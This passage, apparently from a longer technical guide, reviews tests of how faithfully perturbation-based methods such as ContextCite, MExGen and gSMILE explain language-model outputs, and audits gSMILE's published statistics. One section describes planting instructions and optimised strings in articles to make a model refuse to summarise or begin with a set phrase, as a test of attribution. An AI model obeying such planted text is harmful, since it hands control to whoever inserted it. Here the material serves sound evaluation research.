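| CNN/Daily Mail, DistilBART | 13.5 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Llama-3 8B | 26.4 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 62.7 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
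| SQuAD, Llama-3 8B | 56.4 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

MExGen's LIME beats PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight rows. But removing one unit at a time does nearly as well, so the regression can't explain most of the advantage. Some of it probably comes from MExGen's division of the text into sentences, phrases and words. For DistilBART on XSUM, Monteiro Paes and colleagues controlled for this by giving ordinary LIME the same units and a matching number of queries. MExGen's variant was still clearly better, which is good evidence for keeping the deletions small.

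DeepSeek-V3 and the smaller Granite 3.3 were also asked to rank the parts of their own input. DeepSeek-V3's rankings had an area of 13.5 on CNN/Daily Mail, close to the 14.1 of MExGen's LIME. On XSUM, with log probability as the output score, Granite's rankings had an area of 9.5, compared with 18.9 for MExGen's LIME. Asking the model takes little computation, but it is an unreliable substitute for altering the input.

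The result of a ranking test depends on the output score and the cut-off. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that an explanation generally did best when they evaluated it with the same score used to fit it, so using a different score makes the test harder to pass. For Flan-T5-Large on SQuAD, MExGen led PartitionSHAP only until about a tenth of the tokens had been removed, so a later cut-off would have favoured PartitionSHAP more.

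The curve also needs a random order for comparison, because removing any text tends to lower the score. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports a test in which removing the top three segments lowered the average log-likelihood of the original answer by 0.879 with SHAP's ranking and by 0.107 with a random one. The typical token's probability therefore fell to about 42 per cent of its original value with SHAP's ranking and 90 per cent with the random one. In another test, the random ranking produced a drop of 0.269, so a drop of 0.3 could be strong evidence for a ranking on one data set and almost no evidence on another.

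A surrogate can rank words much better than a random ranking would and still have wrong coefficients. In the two-word example, the surrogate ranks the words correctly, and removing both has the predicted effect. The explanation would therefore pass a ranking test, even though the second word's coefficient is ten times its measured effect.

### Comparing the predicted and actual order of outputs

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) combine a ranking test with a test that uses all the coefficients in *ContextCite*. Their method, also called ContextCite, explains an answer that a model generated from a supplied text. The features are usually the text's sentences, and each random mask keeps about half of them. The output score is the logit of the probability that the model assigns to its original answer. A lasso regression without kernel weights is fitted to these scores to give the coefficients.

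In one example, 32 masks were enough for a text of 98 sentences. A lasso can work with so few masks because usually only a few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this by deleting sentences one at a time and counting those that changed the answer's probability by at least a factor of two.

Their ranking test measures how much the answer's log probability drops after removing the top one, three or five sentences. For a single sentence, trying every deletion finds the largest possible drop, so an analyst can compare removing the top-ranked sentence with the best single deletion as well as with a random one.

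The second test is the linear datamodeling score. The analyst draws $m$ new masks $v_1,\dots,v_m$ and adds up the coefficients of the sentences that each mask keeps. The score is Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$ between these sums and the model's actual outputs:

$$\text{LDS}=\rho\Big(\big\{f(v_i)\big\}_{i=1}^{m},\ \Big\{\sum_j\beta_jv_{ij}\Big\}_{i=1}^{m}\Big).$$

If no two values are tied, and $d_i$ is the difference between the predicted and actual rank of mask $i$, the correlation is

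$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}.$$

The LDS uses only the order of the outputs, whereas R-squared uses their sizes. Multiplying every coefficient by ten would leave the LDS unchanged but push R-squared far below zero. The LDS is therefore useful for methods whose scores have no units, but it can't confirm that a coefficient of 0.20 means a drop of 0.20. The LDS is also an unsquared correlation, so a value of 0.87 means that the predicted ranks account for about 76 per cent of the variance of the actual ranks.

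Like R-squared, the LDS can be high even when the surrogate gets a weak feature wrong. In the restaurant review, the surrogate gives "honestly" the wrong sign, yet it ranks all eight masks correctly except the top two, which it swaps. The rank correlation, allowing for ties, is 0.98.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three data sets, with two small models. With 32 masks, it matched or beat single deletions and methods based on attention, gradients and text similarity. Trinh and colleagues later measured its LDS for Llama 3 8B at 0.97 on TyDi QA, 0.87 on HotpotQA and 0.94 on CNN/Daily Mail. They point out that such tests favour methods built on the same kind of removal. ContextCite fits its coefficients to random masks, and the LDS tests them on more random masks. The high values show that the coefficients predict outputs well when half the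 text is missing, but the user's prompt had no text missing.

### Keeping only the selected text

Removal can make important text look unimportant if the rest of the prompt contains the same information. The complementary test sends only the selected features and checks whether the answer survives. Trinh and colleagues express both results as shares of the accuracy that the full text adds:

$$\text{kept}=\frac{A_{\text{selected}}-A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{none}}},\qquad \text{lost}=\frac{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{rest}}}{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{none}}}.$$

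Here $A$ is the share of questions the model answers correctly when given the selected passages, no passages, all passages, or only the unselected ones. In a test on multiple-choice cybersecurity questions, each with six passages, a method called TracLLM selected three passages per question. For Qwen3 32B, these three alone kept 100 per cent of the accuracy gained from all six, but removing them lost only 44 per cent of that gain. The other three evidently contained much of the same information. The removal test alone would have underrated the selection, while keeping only the selection would have suggested that the model needed those three passages.

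*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* uses the same pair of tests to compare LIME with a trained interpreter, a small network that picks out influential sentences without querying the language model. The prompts were lists of facts from which the model had to write a biography. The researchers chose a sentence of the biography, then ran the model with only the facts picked out as influential and again without them. A separate model judged whether each new output still entailed the chosen sentence, and the researchers subtracted the second result from the first.

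For Llama 3.1 8B, this difference was 0.131 for LIME and 0.108 for the interpreter, and for Gemma 2 9B it was 0.250 for LIME and 0.228 for the interpreter. LIME's lead was small on this measure but large on the similarity of text embeddings, where the differences for Llama were 0.301 for LIME and 0.023 for the interpreter. A random selection had negative differences on both measures.

These comparisons are fair only if the methods select the same number of facts. A method that selected every fact would do extremely well, because keeping its selection would leave the prompt intact and removing it would leave nothing. The test keeps every fact with a positive score, and the interpreter's training includes a penalty that favours short selections, so some of LIME's lead may come from selecting more facts. Removing a short selection also leaves most of the prompt, which tends to make the difference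 negative, so the random result is less damning than it looks.

### Planting a known answer

Another approach compares the explanation with a known answer. Often this is a set of words that people marked as good reasons for the output, as in the LIME-LLM experiments, but agreement with those words measures only plausibility.

A user study by Monteiro Paes and colleagues shows how far plausibility and faithfulness can differ. They showed 88 machine-learning practitioners pairs of explanations of the same summary. 57 per cent thought the explanation based on text similarity better described how the model had produced the summary, and 35 per cent chose the one based on log probabilities. Yet the log-probability explanations had done well across the different evaluation scores in the automated tests. The researchers acknowledge that the study measured perception and not necessarily fidelity.

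The analyst can know which word the model uses by putting a rule in the fixed instruction, such as "Answer 'accept' if the message contains the word 'harbour', and 'reject' otherwise." The message would have twenty words, including "harbour" and a decoy such as "urgent" that looks important but is not in the rule.

The analyst first has to confirm that the model follows the rule by querying it directly with and without "harbour", while other words are also missing. If the model follows the rule in every case, the output score for "accept" equals the mask entry for "harbour". The correct coefficient is then 1 for "harbour" and 0 for every other word, including the decoy, and R-squared is 1.

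A linear surrogate should find this answer easily, so a failure usually comes from a mistake in the procedure, such as explaining the wrong class, applying masks to the wrong words or using too strong a penalty. The analyst can make the test harder with a rule that requires two words or one that accepts either of them. Deleting one of the words from the full message then has an effect of 1 under the first rule and 0 under the second, as in the AND and OR models, and the surrogate may estimate this effect incorrectly.

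Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted text in articles to test whether ContextCite would find it. Some insertions were handwritten instructions, for example to begin the answer with a certain phrase. Others were strings that an algorithm had optimised to make the model refuse to summarise the article. ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95 per cent of the time. However, the sets for the small model Phi-3-mini had only 20 handwritten cases and 22 optimised ones, and the optimised cases were the successes from 1,000 attempts. Even if ContextCite ranked the planted text first in all 20 handwritten cases, its true failure rate could be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

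Their failures show why the analyst has to confirm the planted cause. In one, an inserted instruction made the model mention 10-ball in an answer about a pool player, but the rest of the answer still came from the article. ContextCite ranked the instruction among the top three sentences, which may fairly describe its influence. In another, a planted string was meant to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise an article about the town of Tupper Lake, but ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a man who had set himself on fire in protest. The model refused even without the string, so the explanation was probably right and the supposed known answer was wrong.

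A method that recovers planted rules may still explain ordinary prompts incorrectly. A planted rule usually gives one word a large effect and the others none, while an ordinary answer may depend on many weak, interacting features. The planted instruction also makes the model behave in a way it otherwise wouldn't. The analyst can make planted prompts more realistic by using a weak effect, several relevant words or a longer text, as long as direct queries can still confirm the answer.

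### The cost of testing, and cheaper models

For a 20-sentence prompt, the deletion test takes about 30 queries, and a ranking test with five removal steps and four random orders takes 25. Together they add about 55 queries, a small addition to an explanation fitted with 200 masks. Planted prompts take more queries because each needs a full explanation, but the analyst can reuse the result for every explanation produced by the same procedure.

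Fitting the surrogate is the larger expense if done in LIME's usual way. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, estimate that explaining 50 inputs to GPT-4o with 1,000 queries each costs more than $100. They propose fitting the surrogate to a cheaper model and checking whether the explanation also holds for the expensive one.

The check has two stages. First, the analyst explains a sample of inputs with both models. Each explanation's fidelity is the share of altered inputs on which its surrogate predicts the expensive model's answer. For input $i$, the analyst computes

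$$d_i=q_{\text{cheap}}(x_i)-0.9\,q_{\text{expensive}}(x_i),$$

where $q$ is the fidelity of the explanation built with the cheap or the expensive model. The cheap model passes if a confidence interval for the average of $d_i$ lies above zero. Then, for each new input, the analyst uses the cheap explanation only if both models give the same answer to the unaltered prompt.

On film-review sentences, explanations built with Qwen 2.5 7B predicted GPT-4o's answers 89.6 per cent of the time, compared with 91.7 per cent for explanations built with GPT-4o itself. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the figures were 80.8 and 88.0 per cent. When the first stage approved a cheap model for a task, it was correct 98.9 per cent of the time on average.

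The check measures average fidelity, so it has the same problems as R-squared. If most altered reviews keep their original label, a surrogate can predict nearly all the labels while ranking the words badly. Two models can also give the same label for different reasons.

Liu and colleagues' experiment on shortening prompts is closer to a real test of the explanations. They removed the least important worked examples from GPT-4o's prompts for as long as it kept 90 per cent of its original performance. Averaged over eight tasks, random removal cut 46 per cent of the examples, the cheap explanations 55 per cent and GPT-4o's own explanations 60 per cent. They report that the cheap explanations reached 91.3 per cent of the performance of GPT-4o's own, but the cheap explanations achieved only about 65 per cent of the improvement over random removal that GPT-4o's own did. The cheap explanations are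 therefore useful for saving money on prompts, but they may still be wrong about many individual examples.

The reported saving of 90.5 per cent also depends on running the cheap models locally and counting their cost as zero. At the API prices that Liu and colleagues list, the best cheap models would save about 87 per cent. The first stage can require up to 50 explanations built with the expensive model, so the method saves nothing for someone who has only one prompt to explain. That person could still fit a surrogate to a cheap model, then use 30 queries to the expensive model to test the drops that the surrogate predicts.

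The trained interpreter in the biography experiment also uses fewer queries than LIME only when there are many prompts. Training it took 20,000 queries to the language model, after which it needed none. LIME used 1,000 queries per prompt, so the researchers put the break-even point at 20 prompts. But those prompts averaged about 15 sentences, so with ten masks per sentence LIME would need only about 150 queries per prompt. That would move the break-even point to about 133 prompts, although LIME might be less accurate. Explaining a different language model would require training the interpreter again.

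## An audit of a published explanation

Held-out R-squared and coefficient stability are most useful together, because the likely cause of a poor value on one depends on the value of the other.

| Held-out R-squared | Coefficients | Likely cause | What the analyst may say | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Stable | The response is nearly additive over this design, and there are enough masks | The coefficients are average effects over these altered prompts | Delete the top features from the original prompt, then try another design |
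| High | Unstable | The masks rarely separate some features, or their effects are nearly equal | The surrogate predicts well, but the order of those features is uncertain | Vary the features independently, merge them or report a tie |
| Low | Stable | Interactions, or decoding noise averaged over many masks | The coefficients are average effects that leave much of the variation unexplained | Estimate the noise ceiling, then add pairs of features |
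| Low | Unstable | Too few masks, noisy answers or an output that hardly moves | Nothing yet about individual features | Check the spread of the output scores, then add masks |

Any cut-off for "high" or "stable" is a convention. An analyst might call an R-squared of 0.8 high, and a coefficient stable if it keeps its sign in 19 of 20 runs, but neither number transfers to another task. As earlier examples showed, a surrogate with exactly the right coefficients can have an R-squared of 0.04 when the output score is a single yes-or-no answer, and even a very small coefficient keeps its sign if each run uses enough masks. It makes more sense to compare R-squared with the noise ceiling, and to compare the spread of a coefficient with the smallest difference that would change the reader's conclusion.

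Readers of a published explanation often have no held-out R-squared, but they can still learn a lot by checking the reported numbers against one another. The example here is gSMILE, a variant of LIME for generative models.

### How gSMILE explains a prompt

*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to the question "What is the meaning of life?" It tests gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 2.1, all now several generations old.

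The features are the words of the prompt, and each mask deletes some of them. The output score is the Wasserstein distance between the new answer and the answer to the original prompt, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another. For text, gSMILE uses a version called Word Mover's Distance, which moves the words of one text to the words of the other in an embedding space. Replacing "life" with "existence" adds little distance compared with replacing it with "banana".

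The kernel weight depends on the same kind of distance, this time between the two prompts:

$$\pi_i=\exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{\delta_i}{\sigma}\right)^2\right),$$

where $\delta_i$ is the distance of altered prompt $i$ from the original and $\sigma$ is the kernel width. A weighted linear regression then predicts the output distances from the masks, and a heatmap shows the coefficients. Dehghani and colleagues don't state the kernel width, so a reader can't calculate the effective number of masks.

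The output score needs care here because the question has many reasonable answers. If the model samples its answers, even resending the original prompt produces a distance above zero. The distance can also level off as more words are deleted. Once deleting "meaning" has changed the subject of the answer, also deleting "life" may add little. An additive surrogate can't represent this leveling off, so some lack of fit is likely.

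gSMILE also tests whether each output distance is statistically significant, and the described procedure excludes altered prompts whose distance isn't. This is a questionable step. If the answer stays the same after a word is deleted, that is evidence that the word doesn't matter, and the filter would discard it.

### Checking the R-squared values

With 32 altered prompts, Dehghani and colleagues report a weighted R-squared of 0.710 for GPT-3.5, 0.707 for Llama 3.1 and 0.697 for Claude 2.1. The adjusted values are 0.641, 0.636 and 0.624. The two sets of values together reveal the number of features. For GPT-3.5,

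$$\frac{1-R^2_{\text{adj}}}{1-R^2}=\frac{1-0.6409}{1-0.7104}=1.24=\frac{31}{25}=\frac{n-1}{n-k-1},$$

which gives $n=32$ masks and $k=6$ features, one for each word. The other two models give the same result. The adjustment therefore counted all 32 masks, so either the significance filter removed none of them or the formula counted masks that weren't in the fit.

It is less clear which R-squared this is. For the weighted version, Dehghani and colleagues print a formula that uses the weighted mean but has no weights in either sum. This is one of the mixed variants that can differ noticeably from the correct value. Dehghani's thesis, *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, prints the formula with weights in both sums but gives the same results. At most one of the two formulas can describe the calculation in general. The paper names a public code repository, where anyone who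 wants to use the values should check which formula produced them.

Both documents describe the fit on the altered prompts and report no held-out masks, so these R-squared values are best read as in-sample. They also don't support ranking the three models. With 32 masks, an R-squared near 0.7 has a standard error of at least 0.06 by the usual approximation, and the models differ by only 0.014. Dehghani and colleagues also give a second value for Claude 2.1 with 32 masks, 0.721, which would move it from last place to first.

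That second value comes from a comparison of different numbers of masks. The tables for this comparison omit the prompt, but it is probably the same question, because every row implies six features and the first rows for GPT-3.5 and Llama match the earlier results exactly.

The table below shows R-squared with the adjusted value in brackets. The standard deviation (SD) of the output scores isn't in the paper, but if R-squared is correctly weighted, the SD is $\sqrt{\text{WMSE}/(1-R^2)}$, where WMSE is the reported weighted mean squared error.

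| Masks | GPT-3.5 | SD | Llama 3.1 | SD | Claude 2.1 | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.71 (0.64) | 0.37 | 0.71 (0.64) | 0.35 | 0.72 (0.65) | 0.36 |
| 64 | 0.34 (0.27) | 0.31 | 0.48 (0.43) | 0.22 | 0.37 (0.30) | 0.14 |
| 128 | 0.45 (0.42) | 0.24 | 0.24 (0.21) | 0.11 | 0.15 (0.11) | 0.10 |
| 256 | 0.43 (0.41) | 0.14 | 0.24 (0.22) | 0.09 | 0.27 (0.25) | 0.16 |

R-squared is highest with 32 masks for all three models. Dehghani and colleagues conclude that agreement peaks early, and suggest 64 to 128 masks as a compromise between R-squared and error. Part of the early peak is chance, since fitting six features to noise gives an expected R-squared of 0.19 with 32 masks and 0.02 with 256. But adjusted R-squared falls almost as much. Very uneven kernel weights could explain this, because if the effective number of masks were 10 instead of 32, the expected R-squared from noise would be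 about 0.67.

Another problem is that the standard deviation of the output scores falls by more than half for every model as the number of masks increases. It should stay roughly the same if only the number of masks changed. The printed formula, which has no weights in its sums, implies a similar fall. Something else must have changed between the runs, such as the kernel width, the choice of masks or the scaling of the distances. The smaller spread also explains why the errors shrink with more masks, since there was less variation to predict. Dehghani and colleagues take the smaller errors as a sign of a finer approximation.

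### How the distance measure was chosen

Dehghani and colleagues chose Word Mover's Distance for both prompts and answers after a comparison on GPT-3.5. They tried five combinations of distances with each of two surrogates, ordinary weighted regression and BayLIME, a Bayesian version of LIME distinct from the BayesLIME described earlier. From ten R-squared values ranging from 0.23 to 0.71, they adopted the combination with the highest, which is also the main fidelity result for GPT-3.5. Picking the highest of ten values favours one that is high by chance, so a fair result would need new masks or another prompt.

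Changing the output distance also changes the quantity that the surrogate predicts. A distance with a higher R-squared is easier to predict from the masks, but it doesn't necessarily capture the meaning of the answers better.

The figures for the winning combination are hard to reconcile. No linear surrogate can have a smaller weighted squared error than weighted least squares on the same data, yet BayLIME, also linear, has an error of 0.0118 and weighted least squares has 0.0388. The two surrogates can't have used the same scores and weights. The table's label gives 30 masks, but all ten adjusted values fit 32 masks and six features. These discrepancies may have innocent causes, such as a fresh set of answers for each surrogate, but they mean the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the distance or of the surrogate.

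### Sending all the possible prompts

Six words allow only $2^6=64$ keep-or-delete masks, including the original prompt and an empty one, so the runs with 128 and 256 masks must have repeated many of them. If each word has an even chance of being kept, 32 random masks include about 25 different prompts, 64 include about 41, and 256 include nearly all of them. The larger runs should give R-squared values close to the value for all 64 masks. The values at 128 and 256 masks agree for GPT-3.5, at about 0.44, and for Llama 3.1, at about 0.24, and these are probably a better guide than 0.71. For Claude 2.1, R-squared nearly doubles between 128 and 256 masks, and random sampling of masks alone is unlikely to explain this.

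Sampling is unnecessary for such a short prompt. An analyst can send each of its 63 non-empty versions ten times, for a total of 630 queries. That is fewer than the 1,024 altered prompts that Dehghani and colleagues used to explain a single instruction for solving arithmetic problems.

The resulting data would settle most of the questions about fit:

- The average answers to the 63 prompts would give the additive coefficients with no error from the choice of masks.
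- The variation among the ten answers to each prompt would give the noise ceiling.
- If R-squared stayed well below the ceiling, the rest would be interaction, and the analyst could estimate the effect of every pair of words.
- The six prompts that lack one word would show the effect of each deletion from the original question.
- The analyst could fit a surrogate to 32 of the prompts, test it on the other 31, and repeat this with many random splits to get a held-out R-squared.

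Since the answers are saved, the analyst could also compare distance measures, kernel widths and surrogates on the same data. But even with full enumeration, prompts such as "What the of" would still make no sense, and it would still be unclear whether a large distance means a different view of life's meaning or only different wording. Results from one six-word prompt would also be weak evidence of how the method performs on long prompts.

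### Repeated runs and a small edit

Dehghani and colleagues repeated the explanation ten times for each model with 64 masks. The coefficients had a standard deviation of 0.0046 for GPT-3.5, 0.0663 for Llama 3.1 and 0.0331 for Claude 2.1. They conclude that GPT-3.5 gives the most reliable attributions for this prompt.

The published errors allow a rough check on the cause. If the masks have equal weight and keep each word half the time, the expected variation in each coefficient between runs that draw new masks is $2s/\sqrt n$. The typical size of the six coefficients should also follow from R-squared and the spread of the scores.

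| Model | Reported SD | Expected with new random masks | Typical coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.005 | 0.066 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.066 | 0.041 | 0.12 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.07 |

The coefficients for GPT-3.5 vary about fourteen times less than they would with new random masks, so the ten runs probably used the same masks and received almost the same answers. With 64 masks, they may even have used the complete set. In that case, the 0.0046 is almost no evidence of how much the coefficients would change with another seed, and mainly reflects nearly deterministic decoding.

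If the runs for the other two models also reused their masks, their larger standard deviations must come from decoding. If they didn't, the masks could account for most of the variation. Llama's coefficients vary even more than the formula predicts, which could be due to uneven kernel weights or to a new reference answer in each run, since every distance depends on that answer. The paper doesn't report the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, so the difference between the models could come from different settings. Repeating the runs with fixed masks, and then with new ones, would separate the variation due to masks from the variation due to decoding.

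Whatever the cause, the variation for Llama and Claude is about half the size of a typical coefficient, so words with similar coefficients would often swap ranks from one run to the next.

Dehghani and colleagues also tested the effect of a small edit. They added a token, which appears in the thesis as "\*\*\*", to the end of each of ten prompts and compared the sets of important words before and after. The average Jaccard index was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 and 0.44 for Claude 2.1.

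These values need two baselines. The first is the overlap expected by chance, which depends on how many words count as important. If the explanation picked three words out of six, two random sets of three would have an average index of 0.37, not far below 0.44. The second is the overlap between two runs on the unedited prompt. This overlap might also be about 0.45 when coefficients vary as much as Llama's and Claude's, and the edit would then have had no detectable effect. The asterisks may also have changed the models' answers, in which case the explanation ought to change.

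The same caution applies to a comparison of gender terms, which has more serious implications. Dehghani and colleagues applied the method to the question with "from men's perspective" added, and then with "from women's perspective". They report that GPT-3.5 tended to give "women" more weight than "men", and suggest that gender terms influence the model unequally. But the two words come from different prompts, and each coefficient is based on distances from a different original answer. To support a claim about bias, an analyst would need to run both prompts repeatedly and compare the answers directly.

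### A correlation across three models

For ten prompts, Dehghani and colleagues marked the words they considered critical, such as "meaning" and "life", and checked whether these received larger coefficients than the others. The AUC was 0.84 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 and 0.88 for Claude 2.1, so the explanations usually gave more weight to the words a person would expect. This is evidence of plausibility, although the paper's conclusion calls Claude's 0.88 the highest "attribution fidelity". The paper actually measures fidelity by R-squared, and Claude's was the lowest in the main comparison.

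To measure faithfulness, Dehghani and colleagues correlated these scores with the models' published benchmark accuracy.

| Model | Benchmark accuracy | AUC for the marked words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 70.0% | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 | 68.8% | 0.84 |
| Claude 2.1 | 78.5% | 0.88 |

The correlation is 0.994. The paper interprets this as a sign that explanations are more faithful for more accurate models, and that attribution faithfulness can serve as a practical proxy for a model's reliability.

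Three points can easily produce a very high correlation. If the two quantities were unrelated and normally distributed, the probability of a correlation at least this strong in either direction would be

$$p=\frac{2}{\pi}\arccos(0.994)\approx0.07.$$

This misses the conventional 5 per cent level. Dehghani and colleagues also calculated correlations for two other measures of agreement with the marked words. Both were about 0.80, with a $p$ of about 0.41. The correlation of 0.994 is also fragile because GPT-3.5 and Llama have the same AUC, so it depends on the contrast between Claude and the other two. If Llama's AUC had been 0.86 instead of 0.84, the correlation would have been 0.80.

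The benchmark figures come from three different sources. The GPT-3.5 figure is a score on MMLU, the set of exam questions mentioned earlier, and the Llama figure is an average from the evaluation site Vals.ai, so they may not measure the same thing.

More data wouldn't fix the measure, because benchmark accuracy isn't faithfulness. An explanation of a poor model can be faithful. If a model ignores the word "life" and gives a bad answer as a result, a faithful explanation gives "life" a coefficient near zero. Because the researchers marked "life" as critical, this correct coefficient would lower the AUC. Testing faithfulness requires deleting words from the original prompt. Dehghani and colleagues propose something similar as future work, changing single tokens while holding the rest of the context fixed. The thesis chapter on language models leaves out the 0.994 correlation.

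### Which claims survive

The audit supports only modest claims. For this prompt, a sum of separate word effects reproduces part of the variation in the answers' distances, at least on the masks used for the fit. The largest coefficients usually belong to words the researchers considered important. GPT-3.5's coefficients hardly changed between runs under the settings used. With 60 masks, gSMILE takes 5 to 9 per cent longer than LIME.

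Testing the broader claims requires further runs. Those listed in the table can all use the 63 prompts with saved answers, except the test of the edit, which requires a second set of prompts with the asterisks added.

| Claim | Evidence so far | Run that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The surrogate has high fidelity | Adjusted R-squared between 0.11 and 0.65, with no held-out masks | Fit on 32 prompts and test on the other 31, over many splits |
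| Word Mover's Distance works best for prompts and answers | The best of ten in-sample values, from inconsistent data | Refit all ten combinations to the same answers, then repeat on other prompts |
| GPT-3.5 gives the most consistent explanations | Ten runs, with the source of variation unknown | Use the same temperature for every model, first with fixed masks and then with new ones |
| gSMILE is more stable than LIME | Stability figures for gSMILE only | Explain the original and edited prompts with both methods, several times each |
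| Explanations are more faithful for more accurate models | A correlation across three models | Compare each word's coefficient with the measured effect of deleting it |

Llama 3.1 is the most practical of the three models for checking the published results. Meta released its weights, so the runs don't depend on a company keeping an old model online. The newer applications listed in the thesis concern other tasks. It uses gSMILE to explain how the words of an instruction affect an edited image, and it lists a related paper on answering questions with a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. For language models, it reprints the results for the same three systems. An analyst who wants to use gSMILE on a current model will have to repeat the runs on that model, because the published R-squared values and stability figures don't carry over.
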